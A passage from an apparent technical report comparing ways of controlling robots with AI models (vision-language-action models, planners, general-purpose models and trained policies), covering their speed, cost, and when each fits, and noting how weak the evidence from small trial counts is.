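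| Planner with a VLA | The same as a VLA | About a second for the planner | A GPU and repeated planner calls | The current subtask, if it is in words | The two models interpret a command differently |
| General-purpose model, step by step | None | About 30 seconds with GPT-6 Astra | Roughly $2 to $24 per task | Images, notes, code and each command | Contact, precise movement or moving objects |
| General-purpose model that trains a small policy | Simulated runs, on top of the policy's earlier training | The same as a VLA | A GPU | The programs that produced the training runs | Probably differences between simulation and reality |

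Letting a general-purpose model control a robot arm directly is a reasonable choice for an unfamiliar, one-time job with no robot data, provided nothing in the scene moves while the model computes its next action.

Preparing a control program in advance is easier to justify when a task will be repeated many times. RHO's search for a program cost $2,821, which would pay for about 225 episodes with the final JustRUA harness. The two systems ran different tasks, so this is only a rough guide to how many repetitions justify the upfront cost. A frozen program is attractive if the objects and starting positions vary only within a known range, but a trained policy is a better fit if the movement depends on constant correction from images.

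When a robot has to react quickly, the large model can't be the only controller. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 decisions a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

A VLA makes sense when a company has demonstrations of the task and the movement is the difficult part, as in RoboDojo's tube insertion. Adding a planner is worthwhile when people's requests vary more than the movements do. The MolmoAct results suggest not adding one if the VLA already does the whole job well.

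When an agent already has reliable skills and mainly needs to combine them, the simplest choice is to have the language model pick from a list of those skills. A conventional planner becomes more useful when the order of steps matters, such as when a door must be unlocked before the agent can go through it. Having the model supply a reward suits motions like pen spinning, which are easier to judge than to describe.

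The evidence for these choices is uneven. RoboDojo's full evaluation has 2,100 trials, but many comparisons between arrangements use five per task. A method that succeeds in three of five trials could have a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Pooling tasks reduces this uncertainty but makes the result depend on which tasks the researchers chose, as happened with block swapping.
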